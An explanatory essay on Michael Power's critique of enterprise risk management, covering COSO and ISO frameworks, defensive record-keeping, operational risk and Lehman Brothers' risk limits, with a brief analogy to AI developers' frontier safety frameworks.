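# Michael Power's critique of enterprise risk management and its lessons for AI safety frameworks

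## Enterprise risk management and Power's three works

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a single process, overseen by the board of directors, for identifying, assessing and controlling all of an organisation's risks. Companies used to handle most risks separately. For example, a treasurer watched exchange rates and a safety officer watched accidents, but nobody had to assess the two risks together. From the mid-1990s regulators, accountants and consultants pressed for one system covering all risks, and hospitals, schools and charities took up risk management along with banks and listed companies.

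Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), criticised this movement between 2004 and 2009. He argued that organisations were putting more and more effort into documentation and protection against blame while giving less attention to danger itself, and that the 2008 financial crisis had exposed faults in the design of ERM. The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish safety policies with a similar structure, so his criticism may apply to them too.

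### The steps, with an example

Most definitions of ERM draw on COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004). COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The document defines ERM, roughly, as a continuing process that the board, managers and staff carry out, both when they choose a strategy and throughout the organisation. They use it to spot events that could affect the organisation and to keep risk within agreed limits, so that they can be reasonably confident of meeting their objectives.

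Enterprise risk management starts with objectives, because it defines every risk as a risk to an objective. For example, an imaginary dairy company with a refrigerated warehouse might have the objective of making a £10 million profit for the year.

Managers then list the events, inside and outside the company, that could keep it from meeting its objectives. COSO wants them to pass events that help back to whoever sets the strategy. The dairy's list includes a long power cut that spoils the stock.

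The next step is to assess likelihood and impact. The dairy's engineers put the chance of such a loss at 10% a year and the cost at £4 million, which gives an expected loss of £400,000 a year. This is the "inherent" risk, before any action to reduce it. Managers will later repeat the calculation for the "residual" risk, which remains once protection is in place.

Whether £400,000 is too much depends on the company's risk appetite, the amount of risk it declares itself willing to bear. Management considers this limit when it sets strategy, and the board must agree to it. The dairy's board has agreed that no single event may carry an expected loss above £150,000 a year or cost more than £3 million if it happens. The power cut breaches both limits. Real appetite statements are seldom this precise, and Power's 2009 objections to ERM begin with the concept of appetite.

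Managers now choose a response. They can avoid the risk (close the warehouse), accept it, share it (buy insurance) or reduce it. The dairy reduces it with two controls, a backup generator and a temperature alarm, which together cost £90,000 a year. The engineers estimate that these lower the chance of spoilage to 4%. They also estimate that the loss falls to £2.5 million, because the alarm gives staff time to move some of the milk. The residual expected loss is £100,000, which is within both limits.

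The next steps are monitoring and reporting. Staff test the generator every month, and managers report the results to the board. Suppose the generator fails to start in several tests and the engineers raise their estimate of the chance of spoilage to 8%. The expected loss is now £200,000, which is over the limit, so the board must either pay for more protection or openly accept more risk.

So far this is ordinary risk management. The "enterprise" part matters only when there is more than one risk. Suppose the dairy has a second warehouse next door that has the same figures and shares the first one's power supply and generator. Each warehouse manager reports an expected loss of £100,000, and each warehouse passes on its own. But one failure would spoil the stock in both, so the dairy has a 4% chance of losing £5 million, which breaches both of the board's limits. COSO tells management to look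 at risk across the whole entity so that somebody catches this.

Every number in the example rests on an engineer's judgement, and COSO acknowledges that people misjudge and make mistakes. It also acknowledges that employees can collude to get round a control and that managers can override the system. COSO therefore speaks of "reasonable" assurance. Reliable reporting and compliance with the law are largely within an organisation's own control, so ERM should give reasonable assurance of achieving them. Strategic and operational goals, such as the dairy's £10 million, depend on outside events, so ERM gives the board reasonable assurance only that it will learn in good time how far the organisation is moving towards them.

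COSO's 2004 document has eight components: the steps above, plus the organisation's general attitude to risk and its internal flow of information. COSO considers ERM effective if all eight are present and working, with no material weaknesses and with risk inside the appetite. An outsider can check much of this from records, but it is much harder to check whether 4% was the right figure. This difference between what an assessor can verify and what keeps the milk cold is very important to Power's argument.

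### Current versions, and the ISO alternative

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) replaced its 2004 text and is still the current version. It has five components instead of eight and ties risk much more closely to the choice of strategy. On the older view, managers mainly asked what could go wrong with a strategy they had already picked. COSO now wants them to ask also whether the strategy fits the organisation's mission and what risks each alternative carries. In a passage on misconceptions about the 2004 version, COSO says that ERM is neither a list of risks nor a checklist.

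The main alternative comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, is a short set of guidelines for organisations of any kind. Its steps follow much the same sequence as COSO's. An organisation defines its scope and its criteria for judging risk, then identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, treats them, monitors the results, and records and reports them.

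COSO's framework and ISO's guidelines differ mostly in origin and wording. COSO's framework grew out of accounting. The 2004 version incorporated all of an earlier COSO framework for internal control, while the 2017 version treats the two as distinct and refers to internal control only in part. ISO's guidelines have no such origin. In 2004 COSO used "risk" only for harmful events and called helpful ones opportunities, whereas ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. ISO's definition of a control also includes a note that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. Organisations cannot be certified as complying with ISO 31000, although auditors may use it as a guide.

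ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of its *Risk management* in 2023 and has since begun to revise it. The comment period on a committee draft of the third edition closed on 1 March 2026.

### How internal control became a public matter

Internal control is older and more modest than enterprise risk management. It consists of the checks, approvals and records an organisation uses to try to ensure that people follow its rules, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment or counting the stock every month. For a long time, it concerned almost no one but managers and their auditors.

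Arena, Arnaboldi and Azzone (2010), in *The organizational dynamics of Enterprise Risk Management*, trace the change to two waves of corporate scandals. The first was a run of British business failures, including Maxwell, Polly Peck and Barings Bank, and the second came after 2000 and included Enron. After each wave, the authorities wrote new rules that tied internal control to risk management and made both visible to shareholders.

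In Britain the important text was *Internal Control* (1999), guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) known as the Turnbull report. Boards of listed companies had to state in the annual report that they had a continuing process for managing significant risks, and to summarise how they had reviewed their controls. They did not have to say publicly whether the controls worked. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator for corporate governance, replaced the Turnbull guidance in 2014. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, its code has provided since 1 January 2026 for boards to declare whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and to describe any that were not.

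The United States took that step much earlier, in section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (codified as *Management assessment of internal controls*). It required management to publish a yearly assessment of whether the company's controls over financial reporting were effective, and the company's outside accounting firm to attest to that assessment. Critics found the attestation requirement too costly for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*.

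In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) cites Basel II, the then-proposed international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses, as an example of regulators building on organisations' own control systems. Once a supervisor relies on a bank's internal systems, their quality concerns the supervisor as well as the bank.

Power describes this as organisations being turned "inside out". Auditors had long assessed controls privately, to decide how much further checking the accounts needed, but they hesitated to give public opinions on whether controls were effective, partly for fear of liability. The new American rules left them little choice. According to a seminar report that Power repeats, the US securities regulator expected auditors to attach some reservation to one in five of the first opinions under section 404.

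### Power's works

Power came to risk from auditing, starting with *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of audit far beyond company accounts. In it he argued that governments had moved from controlling things directly to overseeing them through regulators and through organisations' checks on themselves, and that organisations then reshaped their work to make it easy to audit. *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, a summary of his research published by his own university, LSE, gives the example of value-for-money audits. These were meant to direct attention to outcomes and to whether policies worked, but in practice they tended to direct it to measurable outputs and costs.

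Three works on risk followed.

- *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), a pamphlet and a lecture: Power argues that professions, insurers and governments, whose job is to handle dangers on behalf of others, are increasingly managing the danger to themselves, which Power calls secondary risk.
- *Organized Uncertainty* (2007), a book: Power argues that the rise of risk management has less to do with real dangers and opportunities than with organisations' need to appear accountable and legitimate, a need that creates a constant demand for proof of action.
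- *The risk management of nothing* (2009), an essay written after the financial crisis: Power argues that ERM, with its thin idea of risk appetite and its reliance on audit trails, offers security that is limited at best and illusory at worst.

Power's target narrowed between 2004 and 2009. In the 2004 lecture he criticised a whole society's attitude to blame, with examples from farming, medicine and university references. By 2009 he was criticising ERM itself. He opened the 2004 lecture by describing how he cleared out twenty years of back issues of two accountancy magazines and noticed that risk became a regular topic only from about the mid-1990s, observations he called "impressionistic". The lecture relies on cases and professional experience, and does not measure how much effort organisations put into protecting themselves.

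Arena and colleagues, who draw directly on Power, followed three companies from 2002 to 2008 and interviewed 23 people there, many of them more than once. They endorse Power's complaint in the 2007 book that COSO's 2004 framework treats control as a mechanical system, designed from the top with little regard for how organisations work. In the companies they studied, ERM took different forms depending on who ran it and what was there before. Some of the staff who implemented it used it to gain influence, and at times they paid little attention to parts that looked like mere formal compliance. The researchers acknowledge that three companies are too few to generalise from.

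COSO recently published a similar complaint. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a paper COSO commissioned on how to apply the 2017 framework, argues without appealing to Power that many ERM programmes produce risk registers and coloured charts that change no decision. In its survey of people who work in risk management, 54% of programmes had a reputation mainly as a compliance or assurance function and 28% as a strategic partner. Only 7% were fully integrated into decisions about strategy. These are perceptions from a profession with an interest in a larger role for itself (98% of respondents thought ERM should have one), and a programme with a reputation for compliance may also control risk well. Still, it is striking that the framework's own sponsor published this complaint 22 years after the first version.

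### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Power published his three works on risk well before AI developers began writing such policies, so the comparison with ERM is an analogy and not part of his argument.

The steps in an AI safety framework are similar to the dairy's. A developer names outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and works out how a model could contribute to them. It then tests its models for the relevant abilities and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will strengthen its safeguards or take some other specific action. Safeguards such as tighter security around the model or filters on its answers correspond to the dairy's generator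 and alarm. Repeated testing and reports to senior management correspond to the monthly checks.

The capability threshold corresponds least closely to its counterpart in enterprise risk management, the risk appetite. Crossing either one is supposed to trigger action, but the dairy's board set its limits in pounds, on the size of a loss and on that size multiplied by its likelihood. A capability threshold marks what a model can do, so a developer can place a model above or below it without estimating how likely misuse is or how much harm would follow.

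## How risk management turns into self-protection and record-keeping

Power's explanation starts with auditors, who manage the danger, on behalf of other people, that a company's accounts contain a serious misstatement. Power calls this a primary risk, meaning one that an organisation or profession is supposed to manage. Since the 1980s auditors have used a formal model of "audit risk", which covers the client's business and the audit's own procedures (a sample of invoices may happen to miss the false ones). Power describes how firms came to include in audit risk a secondary risk, the danger that they would lose money and reputation over a failed audit. Checking more invoices lowers the chance of a misstatement, but an auditor can also lower the chance of a lawsuit by turning away a troublesome client or wording the report more cautiously, neither of which makes anybody's accounts more accurate.

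### From blame to defensible procedure

The process begins with public expectations. Power argues that people in developed economies are much safer from natural dangers than they used to be, but are more conscious of man-made ones and expect organisations to control them. When something goes wrong, they judge the people in charge with hindsight. Some regulators now announce in advance that failures will happen, but Power doubts that this helps much after a failure. A regulator might regard the demise of Equitable Life, a British life insurer, as statistically tolerable, but many people experienced it as a catastrophe.

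Victims can reasonably ask who was responsible, and sometimes somebody was. After the Indian Ocean tsunami, journalists at once asked why nobody had warned people. The question was fair, because the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system. Rowe nevertheless complains about it in *Is risk management dangerous?*, a practitioner's review of Power's 2004 pamphlet, because nothing of that size had struck the region for over 120 years. Blame becomes a problem when experts learn to expect it for any bad outcome, however good the decision behind it.

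An expert in that position needs to be able to show that they took precautions. Rowe's example is the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored the year as two digits. According to Rowe, most people close to the systems thought a modest effort would do, but companies spent heavily on testing because a figure like £30 million was the best defence if something failed. Rowe argues that much of this was waste, since even those who had not taken the problem seriously had no major trouble. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they may have been running software that others had paid to repair. Self-protection is a plausible motive for the spending whether or not it was wasted.

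Concern for reputation then gives organisations many more things to worry about. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, at sea. Calculations had shown that this option would harm the environment least, but Shell had not explained that to the public, and campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations, particularly in Germany. The company lost money over a primary risk that, by those calculations, it had handled well.

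Accountants normally disregard amounts too small to matter, a principle called materiality. Power argues that reputation reverses this principle, because the media and the courts can turn a minor regulatory fine into a much larger problem, and the organisation cannot control whether they do. Competitors of the accounting firm Andersen learned from its collapse that a few employees could bring down the whole firm. A manager who cannot tell which small event will be ruinous has good reason to watch them all, which explains the "everything" in Power's title. Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009), in *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*, add that rankings have the same effect, and that English universities have changed how they work in response to them.

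Monitoring every risk takes a lot of rules. Power uses "legalisation" for the spread of law-like rules inside organisations, whether or not any actual law requires them. Staff imagine legal dangers and build caution into the procedures, and under the control system a particular person is responsible for each kind of risk. People then worry about being seen not to comply as well as about the danger itself, and have less time to deal with the danger. Each rule may be sensible. Closer monitoring of doctors, for example, was an obvious response after Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, turned out to have murdered many of his patients. The damage comes from the accumulation of rules, which nobody chose.

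In the last step, people stop putting their real opinion on record. Power says university teachers write blander references for students than they used to, since a candid sentence gains them nothing and might bring a complaint. Employers learn little from these references, so they hire consultants to look into applicants instead. Power also mentions new British rules on money laundering, which the press expected would lead accountants and lawyers to send the authorities a large number of reports just to protect themselves. In 2004 this was still only a forecast, but a plausible one.

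Suppose accountants see 1,000 unusual transactions in a year, and 10 of them are money laundering. A hundred look seriously suspicious, and these include 8 of the 10. The other 900 look only slightly unusual and include the remaining 2. The police can investigate 100 reports. If accountants report only the seriously suspicious transactions, the police catch 8 of the 10 cases of laundering.

An accountant with one of the slightly odd cases faces a 2 in 900 chance that it is laundering. If the penalty for missing it is £100,000, keeping quiet has an expected cost of about £220, while a report takes £50 worth of time. So the accountant reports it, and so does everybody else, in the same cautious wording. The police receive 1,000 reports that look alike, pick 100 at random, and catch one launderer on average. A single accountant keeping quiet would have made little difference to this result.

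Power does not blame individual teachers, accountants, lawyers or doctors for protecting themselves, which he calls "completely rational". He thinks the problem is so hard to fix because no person or firm gains by being the first to stop.

Power himself raises the objection that if a company's main asset is its good name, protecting that name is its business, and the two kinds of risk are the same. He answers that individual staff still have reason to protect themselves, whatever is good for the company. But self-protection can also benefit others. Legal liability exists partly to make people care about harm to others, and an auditor who checks more invoices for fear of a lawsuit is doing what shareholders want. Self-protection does harm when the action that avoids blame differs from the action that reduces danger. In the money-laundering example, they differ because accountants are penalized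 for missed cases and nobody is penalized for useless reports. Power does not estimate how often the two differ.

### How operational risk became a category

Managers can assign responsibility for a danger only once it has a name. Power devotes a chapter of *Organized Uncertainty* to how banks came to use one such name, "operational risk". He had already told the story in detail in *The Invention of Operational Risk* (2003).

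Banks had always known about fraud, computer failures and clerical errors. But in the early 1990s they treated these as the risks left over after market risk (prices move) and credit risk (borrowers do not repay), and fairly low-status departments handled them. Then the regulators behind Basel II proposed that banks hold capital against these risks, which they called operational risk and defined as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". Power looked at the annual reports of ten major banks, an informal sample, and found that only two had mentioned the concept before 1998. Within a few years there were books, conferences and job titles devoted to operational risk.

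Power argues that the collapse of Barings became an example of operational risk only in retrospect, although it is usually described as the origin of the category. The British bank failed in 1995 after unauthorised trading by one employee, Nicholas Leeson. Regulators were already reviewing their rules, and once they had the category, people could reinterpret the collapse as a failure of operational risk. Power accepts that the danger was real. His point is that somebody had to group fraud, software faults and legal liability together before a bank could appoint one manager for all of them.

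How regulators and banks defined operational risk helped to settle who was to blame. If it means payment errors and system failures, technical staff are responsible, but if it includes what happened at Barings, responsibility falls on senior management, who failed to supervise the trader. Lawyers and internal auditors also had something to gain, and presented their existing work as operational risk management. According to Power, internal auditors gained an audience they could not have imagined in the 1980s.

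Regulators wanted banks to measure operational risk, but the worst losses are too rare to leave much data. A loss that comes once in 50 years has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a five-year record, while card fraud appears constantly. Power cites evidence that organisations tend to collect the data they can get rather than the data they need, and that banks were filling their databases with fairly frequent losses of low to medium size. Banks could pool their records to capture more disasters, but pooled records describe the industry, and the aim was to measure each bank's own risk. Employees also had a reason not to report near misses, since a report could raise the capital charged to their unit.

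The collapse of Barings made the category famous, but the category led banks to measure mostly things unlike that collapse. Still, Power acknowledges that small, frequent losses can add up to a lot, and that banks began to pay more attention to mis-selling and card fraud. The paper relies on regulatory documents and practitioners' commentary from before the new rules took effect, so it is good evidence of how the category came about but not of whether banks became safer.

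### Why the records keep growing

Once a danger has a name and someone responsible for it, outsiders want proof that it is being managed. Power argues in *Organized Uncertainty* that this demand for proof creates new risks to reputation. An organisation can get into trouble over a missing record even when nothing has gone wrong, so it has reason to make its work auditable, meaning that others can check it from records. But auditable work isn't necessarily effective. For example, a company can prove with attendance certificates that its staff sat through half a day of diversity training, but nobody can tell from the certificates whether it treats anyone more fairly.

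People have complained about this for decades, yet organisations keep producing more records. Power tries to explain why in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019, journal publication 2021). An audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone else check what happened, begins with what Power calls primary traces, such as ticked boxes, log entries and survey scores. Other staff then combine these into a report, rating or ranking. Power's new idea is that producing the traces also changes the people who produce them.

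Power describes a "push", which is people's resistance to records they consider crude, and a "pull", which is their attraction to seeing their work confirmed in a form others accept as fact. His example, which he calls "not entirely fictional", is a university researcher who gets an email from a chief executive saying her work has helped his company.

1. The university now has to report on the social and economic impact of its research, and the email can serve as evidence. The researcher thinks the whole exercise is crude. She writes a case study anyway because her dean presses her to. Push is strong and pull is weak.
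2. Her case study gets the top score. The dean congratulates her (and collects a bonus), and colleagues begin to ask her for advice. She still has doubts, but the measure now means something to her. At this stage critics generally want to improve a measure rather than abolish it.
3. She and the colleagues she advises go out looking for such emails, and edit and file them for inspection. Nobody has to press them any more.

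Power's main proposition is that the more often people do this, the more they see the resulting figures as plain facts and the more willing they are to extend the practice, even when there is evidence that it harms the organisation's purpose.

This differs from the standard theory of decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a formal structure for show but keeps working as before. In Power's model, staff may start out that way, but they end up following the procedure sincerely, and the gap is then between the procedure and its purpose. This gap would be harder to detect, because an inspector who checks whether staff do what the documents describe will find that they do.

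People accept record-keeping more readily if it fits the work they already do, if they rate hotels and restaurants in their spare time, or if a powerful specialist department promotes it. Fear of blame is the condition most relevant to Power's 2004 argument. According to Power, people who expect censure hardly resist at all, and from the start they make their records more elaborate than anyone has asked for. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, companies and their advisers documented controls far beyond the formal requirements.

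In the article, Power now concedes that audit trails are not inherently harmful and can help an organisation take a value seriously. Student satisfaction scores are crude and may distort teaching, but they also give the student's experience some weight in decisions. Even the reaction to Sarbanes-Oxley, which he calls a "box-checking" exercise, eventually made internal controls visible to the public. He describes values as always "at risk" in this process, because a value may get no attention unless somebody records it, and the record may then replace the value.

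Power does not give a rule for telling good record-keeping from bad, but one of his examples suggests a distinction. Airline pilots tick off a checklist before take-off, and they normally design the checklists themselves. Ticking an item is part of the safety check as well as a record of it, whereas an attendance certificate only records that someone was present.

### Criticisms of Power's method

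The audit-trail model is partly an answer to criticism of Power's 1997 book. In *The audit society*, an essay of second thoughts on the book, Power (2000) had already conceded that many of its claims needed more empirical support. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) lists three weaknesses that critics had found: the book concentrated on the United Kingdom, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable" (choose cases where the thing to be explained has already happened), and it had no theory of the mechanism by which the effects of auditing persist and change.

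The second weakness also affects the 2004 lecture. Power describes references that became bland and auditors who became defensive. To show that blame was the cause, he would also need to check whether professions that faced little blame stayed frank, and whether any that faced a lot of blame did too. The lecture contains no such comparison.

Power's answer, the audit-trail model, addresses the missing mechanism well but does much less about the other two complaints. The article draws on studies of American law schools and their rankings, so it is not purely British, but it presents no new data. Its main illustration is a stylised story in which everything happens as the model predicts. To his credit, Power turns the model into propositions that others could test, and he doubts that critical reflection would ever disappear as completely as it does in stage three.

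Digital technology also raises the question of how far the older argument still applies. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, calls for research on how that argument needs to change as the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blur. Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, warns that the algorithms behind new auditing technology cannot themselves be audited or understood by humans, and urges the profession to preserve human dialogue in its work.

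### Room for honest mistakes

Power's 2004 proposals are partly for organisations and partly for politics. Inside organisations, he wants less blame, more experimentation, and a form of risk management that can question the control system itself. He also recommends scenario analysis to stimulate imagination rather than to predict. The managers of the imaginary dairy might picture a four-day power cut while the roads are closed. They don't need to believe it will happen or put a probability on it. The exercise is worthwhile if they discover that the backup generator has fuel for only one day, which no monthly test would have shown.

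Power calls his political proposal a politics of uncertainty. People would accept in advance that some reasonable decisions turn out badly, and would not treat every failure as somebody's fault. Professionals would get "safe havens for judgement", where they could give an honest opinion and remain accountable for it. Rowe supports this from a practitioner's perspective and adds that risk managers should openly contradict the assumption that they can eliminate all risk.

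Negligent experts would also want a safe haven. Power acknowledges that professions have lacked accountability in the past and that "outright rogues" would need to be dealt with, but he does not explain how to recognise them.

Suppose that careful surgeons lose 2% of their patients in a certain operation, careless surgeons lose 6% of equally ill patients, and one surgeon in 20 is careless. When a patient dies, the chance that the surgeon is careless rises from 5% to about 14%, so anyone who blames the surgeon because of that death alone will be wrong about six times out of seven. Power's case for tolerance is very strong here. But if 12 of the surgeon's 200 patients have died, the chance of carelessness is about 92%, and tolerance would lead to more deaths. Telling the two situations apart requires a count of the surgeon's operations and deaths.

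Power's remedy also needs records, though of a different kind from the ones he complains about. To excuse a bad outcome, a reviewer has to know what the expert knew at the time and why the expert decided as they did. A frank note of the expert's doubts and reasons is useful for this, but a completed form may not be. However, people stop writing frank notes when they expect someone to use them in a lawsuit. The reviewer also has to understand the work and have no stake in the verdict. The expert's colleagues may have a stake, and outsiders often don't understand the work.

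Power gave the lecture to chartered accountants, with financial support from their institute, and this audience was likely to welcome a plea for more trust in professional judgement. He also made the less welcome point that changing the law on auditors' liability would only slightly reduce the problem, because self-protection had become part of how they worked. He called his own proposals "very idealistic" and incomplete.

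Risk management is hardest to judge when it is meant to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer can count a surgeon's results over hundreds of operations, but a bank can collapse as Barings did only once, so the reviewer has to rely on what people at the bank wrote down beforehand. Those records may be the defensive kind that Power warns about.

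## Power's 2009 objections to ERM and the evidence from the financial crisis

Soon after the financial crisis, the finance professor Philippe Jorion pointed out that many of the institutions that lost heavily had sophisticated risk management systems. According to The Treasurer (2009), the Risk & Insurance Management Society, an American professional body for risk managers, attributed the banks' losses partly to their failure to integrate ERM properly. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power argued instead that the design of ERM was itself at fault.

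### Three objections to the design

ERM assumes that an organisation has a single risk appetite. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, a review of Power's essay, compares ERM to a thermostat, where someone chooses a temperature and the controls correct any departure from it. But a company's sales department, audit department and regulator may each want a different level of risk. Power also thinks that ERM reduces risk appetite to how much capital the organisation can afford to lose. The board of the imaginary dairy could strictly enforce its £150,000 limit without ever discussing whether bonuses encourage sales staff to overfill the warehouse.

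Because ERM came out of accounting, Power expects companies that adopt it to keep adding detailed controls, each with its own documents. In 2004 he explained this mainly by fear of blame. In 2009 he added that staff find the work heavy but reassuring. He describes "a cognitively comfortable world" of routine systems, in which auditable controls are a defence against anxiety. Imagining how the company might fail is uncomfortable, so people have a reason to put it off, and the routine checks also leave them little time for it.

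Power's remaining objection concerns the connections between organisations. Supporters of ERM want companies to "embed" it, for example by writing risk duties into job descriptions. Power replies that this embeds risk management in each company separately. The dairy's head office could notice that two warehouses shared a generator because it owned both. Suppose instead that a rival owns the second warehouse and the two companies have agreed to store each other's milk in an emergency. Each lists the agreement as a control and passes its own audit, but one power cut would ruin both. A careful manager could discover this by asking where the rival gets its electricity, but Power argues that adding controls inside each company does not lead anyone to ask.

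### Power's alternatives

Power would replace the fixed appetite with "risk appetizing", a continuing process in which groups with different values negotiate how much risk is acceptable. He argues that this is closer to how organisations work and less demanding than getting everyone to agree on one number. He also repeats his 2004 call for scenario analysis, and wants people from different disciplines to do it together.

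Power looks to business continuity management to address the connections between organisations. It brings together specialists from different fields to plan how an organisation can keep running through a disaster. For example, someone planning how a dairy would deliver milk without electricity soon has to ask about suppliers, roads and neighbours.

These proposals are sketches. Power's essay is seven pages long, and in the abstract he claims only that business continuity management "may provide clues". That discipline is mainly about surviving a disaster, so a board could not use it to decide how much risk to take. A negotiation also needs some rule for what happens when the parties disagree.

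Some banks already worked in a way closer to Power's ideal. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) studied two banks in detail and drew on 53 interviews at five others. At one of the two, measurement kept spreading into new areas even after internal crises had cast doubt on the methods, as Power's theory predicts. At the other, risk managers distrusted aggregate figures and gave senior managers scenarios and expert opinions instead. The tendency Power describes is real but not inevitable. The alternative had a drawback, because the sceptical risk managers worked closely with the business and were less distinct and independent as a group.

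Later criticism of risk appetite has been mostly conceptual. Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2019), in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'*, argue that organisations rarely settle what the concept measures, and that a limit may encourage managers to take hidden risks to make up for the ones it forbids. They still conclude that risk appetite is a valuable tool that needs more development.

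### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) describes in detail how the bank's limits worked, though he was looking for grounds to sue rather than testing Power's objections.

Lehman had mostly bought assets such as mortgages to resell them. In 2006 it began to keep more of them as investments. By one measure, its holdings of hard-to-sell assets doubled in a little over a year, from $86.9 billion to $174.6 billion.

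Lehman's main safeguard was a firm-wide risk appetite limit, the amount it could lose in a year and still earn an acceptable profit. Staff calculated every day how much of the limit the bank was using. Lehman told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the limit was a "binding constraint". But most people inside the bank understood that senior managers could grant a temporary exemption or raise the limit, and the managers raised it three times.

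| When Lehman set the limit | Limit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2006 | $2.3 billion | Starting point |
| End of 2006 | $3.3 billion | The chief risk officer had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion |
| September 2007 | $3.5 billion | Four days later the bank was $97 million over the new limit |
| January 2008, backdated to December 2007 | $4.0 billion | The previous year's assumptions would have given about $2.5 billion |

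Lehman used a formula to set the limit, and its officers could raise the limit by changing the assumptions, of which forecast revenue was perhaps the most important. Suppose the dairy expects a profit of £10 million and wants to be sure of at least £7 million. It can afford to lose £3 million. If its managers raise the forecast to £12 million, it can afford to lose £5 million, so a 20% higher forecast allows 67% more risk. For 2008 Lehman forecast revenue of $21 billion, which its managers described to the board as "very aggressive". Outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion.

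In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, in Archstone, which owned apartment buildings. The deal included $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake that Lehman hoped to resell quickly. For almost three months risk staff left this stake out of the daily figure, because their calculations kept giving results they considered unreasonable. If they had counted it from the start, Lehman would have been over its limit for much of the summer.

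The board first heard of a breach on 15 October 2007. That day Lehman was using $4.27 billion, 22% more than the limit. Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, instead gave the directors the previous month's average of $3.7 billion. He also had the limit removed from the chart they usually saw. He later told Valukas that he preferred to explain the excess orally.

Lehman had a separate limit on the size of any single loan to finance a takeover. Managers stopped enforcing it in late 2006 because they had lost business because of it, although the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and the head of the credit business both wanted to keep it. Lehman then approved at least 30 loans that exceeded the limit.

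The stress tests had a different fault. Staff used them to estimate what Lehman would lose in 13 or 14 crises, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. When the bank adopted the tests in about 2005, it left out commercial property and private equity, which did not trade freely and were a small part of its portfolio. It then bought much more of both without changing the tests. In 2008 staff ran experimental tests that included them. One gave a loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from the assets that the regular tests excluded. Another gave $13.4 billion, of which $10.9 billion came from those assets. The regular tests had missed about four-fifths of the potential loss, but nobody showed the new results to senior management.

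### Which objection the case supports

Lehman is good evidence that a risk appetite is not fixed, because managers changed the limit when the bank exceeded it. The $3.3 billion figure was apparently a compromise between Antoncic and other senior managers, so Power is right that organisations negotiate their appetite. But Lehman is also a problem for his remedy, because the bank already had a negotiation and the people who wanted more risk were stronger. The directors had agreed with the growth strategy, and none of them told Valukas that fuller information about the breaches would have changed their views. More negotiation would have helped only if someone who wanted less risk had been able to refuse.

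Lehman's stress tests fit the objection about routine checks fairly well. Lehman ran them every month and reported the results to its regulator and its board, but left out many of its riskiest assets. In his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) called the tests meaningless at best and misleading at worst. The SEC knew about the exclusion and did not object. When it learned that Lehman was more than 20% over its risk limit, it asked only the procedural question of whether staff had reported the breach to the right people.

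However, Lehman's internal auditors saw the gap and advised the bank in early 2007 to address the risk of holding large, concentrated positions that it could not sell. The exclusion had also begun as a reasonable shortcut rather than as a result of too much paperwork.

The objection about connections applies mostly to how Lehman finally failed. Its plan for Archstone depended on other institutions buying, but Lehman and its partners sold only $71 million of the deal's $4.6 billion in bridge equity. Lehman also depended on lenders. On 10 September 2008 it announced that it had about $41 billion in cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash. Two days later the true figure was below $2 billion, largely because Lehman had pledged assets to the banks that cleared its trades. After the bankruptcy, losses on Lehman's debt pushed a $62 billion money market fund below a dollar a share.

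Every bank could have stayed within its own limits without learning how many others were relying on the same buyers and lenders. Still, a bank can ask what would happen if its own lenders stopped lending, even if it can't see the whole system.

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, published in 2009 by regulators from several countries, concluded that the crisis had exposed firms that relied too heavily on uninterrupted funding. The group's earlier *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared firms' practices in late 2007. According to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices*, the firms that coped best shared information more freely, valued their own assets more rigorously and managed their funding well. This suggests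 that how a firm uses its risk system matters, as well as its design.

But the 2008 comparison covered just 11 large firms, as The CFO's *Stress test* notes, and the SEC was one of the regulators behind it. It also came too early, since Lehman did not report a quarterly loss until June 2008 and a bank in its position could have looked like a success in the autumn of 2007.

### Design or use?

Valukas told Congress that Lehman's models had accurately measured its risk and shown that it was too high. He said, "Lehman had the procedures; it simply chose to ignore them". This places the fault in how Lehman used the system. But two weeks before the bankruptcy, one of Lehman's risk staff wrote that the risk appetite measures had not given clear enough warnings. The same person complained that risk management lacked authority.

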